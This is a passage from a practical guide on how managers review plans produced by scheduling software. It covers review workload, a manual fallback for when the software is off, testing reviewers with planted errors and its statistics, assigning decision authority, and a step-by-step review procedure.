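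Limiting the number of plans a manager reviews leaves enough time for each one. If forty plans need review and each takes 15 minutes to check, a manager with two hours can check eight. The firm then has to choose who reviews the other 32, or let the low-risk ones through unread. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) gives some support for showing people less advice. Its participants responded much more strongly to advice when they received it for only some of their predictions than when they received it for all of them. The way the researchers presented the advice may have contributed to this stronger response, which helps only if the advice is good.

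Finally, a manager who can switch the software off needs something to use instead. The simplest fallback is the last approved plan, stored where the crew can open it without the system, and someone who can update it by hand. Amazon's warehouse manager got enforcement suspended within minutes, but the accounts do not describe how staff planned the work afterwards. A firm could practise by running one ordinary day each quarter without the software. That day's plan may be worse, but this is better than finding out during a breakdown that nobody can make one.

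### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can estimate how many bad plans its managers miss by planting flawed plans among the real ones. Ordinary records don't show this, because nobody knows which approved plans were bad. Someone who doesn't review plans takes a sound one and adds a realistic flaw. This person might delete the safety inspection, or leave the wiring at 480 hours even though the building has old cabling. The software records the manager's decision, reveals that the plan was a test and stops it from reaching the crew.

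Most of the experiments on wrong recommendations used a similar method. They show that the method can measure whether people detect errors, but not that regular tests make managers more careful. That effect seems plausible, though, if people stop looking for errors when they rarely find any.

Suppose a manager reviews ten planted errors and catches six. Her estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. She would have about a 2.5% chance of catching six or more if her true rate were 26%, and about the same chance of catching six or fewer if it were 88%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a manager who misses most errors from one who catches nearly all of them.

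Ten planted errors are too few to certify a manager, even if she catches them all, because her true detection rate could still be as low as 69%. She would have to catch about 35 in a row to raise that lower bound to 90%. With forty approvals a week and one planted error in every twenty, she would see two a week, so ten would take five weeks and 35 would take more than four months.

The score also depends on how hard the errors are. A manager who did as well as the workers in the emissions experiment would catch about eight out of ten planted slips, but only three out of ten errors that take some understanding of the subject to spot. A firm that plants only typing mistakes will therefore get a score that overstates how well its managers catch errors.

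A test that plants errors in project plans must also count how often managers reject sound plans, because a manager who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong numbers.

Planted errors are more useful for testing the whole review process than for ranking managers. If ten managers each review ten planted errors and together catch 60 of the 100, the interval for the catch rate narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, assuming the managers are similar and their results independent. The firm can then see which errors get through and change the screen, the checklist or the workload. The tests take managers' time and may feel like a trap if the firm introduces them in secret or uses the scores for discipline. The worst outcome would be a planted error reaching a building site, so the firm needs a reliable way to prevent that.

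### Giving the right person authority

Some plans have no suitable reviewer. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* describes a ten-month study of a large online clothing retailer whose buyers each planned the stock for one segment, such as men's denim. A new algorithm found better plans when it could choose across several segments. For example, it could recommend masculine styles for women, which buyers had missed when they planned separately. But the organisation had divided these decisions among its buyers, so no single buyer's job covered the best plans.

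The same thing happens when a solver moves an electrician from one site to another. The manager who loses him sees only the delay, and the manager who gains him has no reason to object. Someone responsible for both sites, or the two managers together, should review the move. The firm could also make the solver plan each site separately, which keeps the reviews simple but may produce a worse overall plan. The clothing study shows that the problem exists, but choosing among these remedies is a matter of judgement.

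Managers also need permission to disagree. A target for fewer overrides encourages them to approve plans they doubt, and a target for more would encourage pointless changes. It would be safer to check whether a sample of approvals and overrides was reasonable given what the manager knew. This takes a senior person's time, and no experiment described here tested it.

### A review procedure for one plan

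The procedure below is for a plan that deserves perhaps half an hour, such as the office refit. No study has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Write down a few estimates before opening the plan.** The manager writes 640 hours and four electricians. *Evidence:* forcing steps made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes in the meal experiment, although the effect on managers may differ.

2. **List what the plan must include.** She notes the safety inspection, site access, staff leave and the old cabling. *Partly evidence:* experts who labelled text found fewer of the passages the software had missed when they worked with its suggestions. Making a list first is a judgement about how to prevent this.

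3. **Check the objective, the rules and the largest estimates.** The software checks the task order and staff limits, so she can concentrate on whether anything is missing or wrong. *Judgement*, with indirect support from the experiments in which people caught more errors when checking was easy.

4. **Investigate the biggest disagreement.** Her estimate is 160 hours above the software's. She asks an electrician about the cabling and does not simply settle on 560. *Partly evidence:* people tended to average the two numbers in the experiments on demand prediction. Asking someone who knows is a judgement.

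5. **Correct the input and solve again.** She changes 480 hours to 640, and the solver finds a plan with four electricians. *Evidence:* car parts buyers raised profit by changing the forecasts that an algorithm used. The experiment did not compare this with editing the final decisions by hand.

6. **Ask for the best version of one serious alternative.** She might keep three electricians and let the job run into a sixth week. *Judgement*, based on what a fair comparison requires.

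7. **Approve the plan, reject it or pass it to someone with more authority, and give a one-line reason in every case.** *Judgement.* The emissions experiment is a reason to make rejecting a plan no more work than approving it.

8. **Save the approved plan outside the system, and record what the work involved as well as how long it took.** *Judgement.* A total of 640 hours would not prove her right on its own. A note that the cabling took 150 hours would be better evidence, and it would give the software something to learn from before the next old building.
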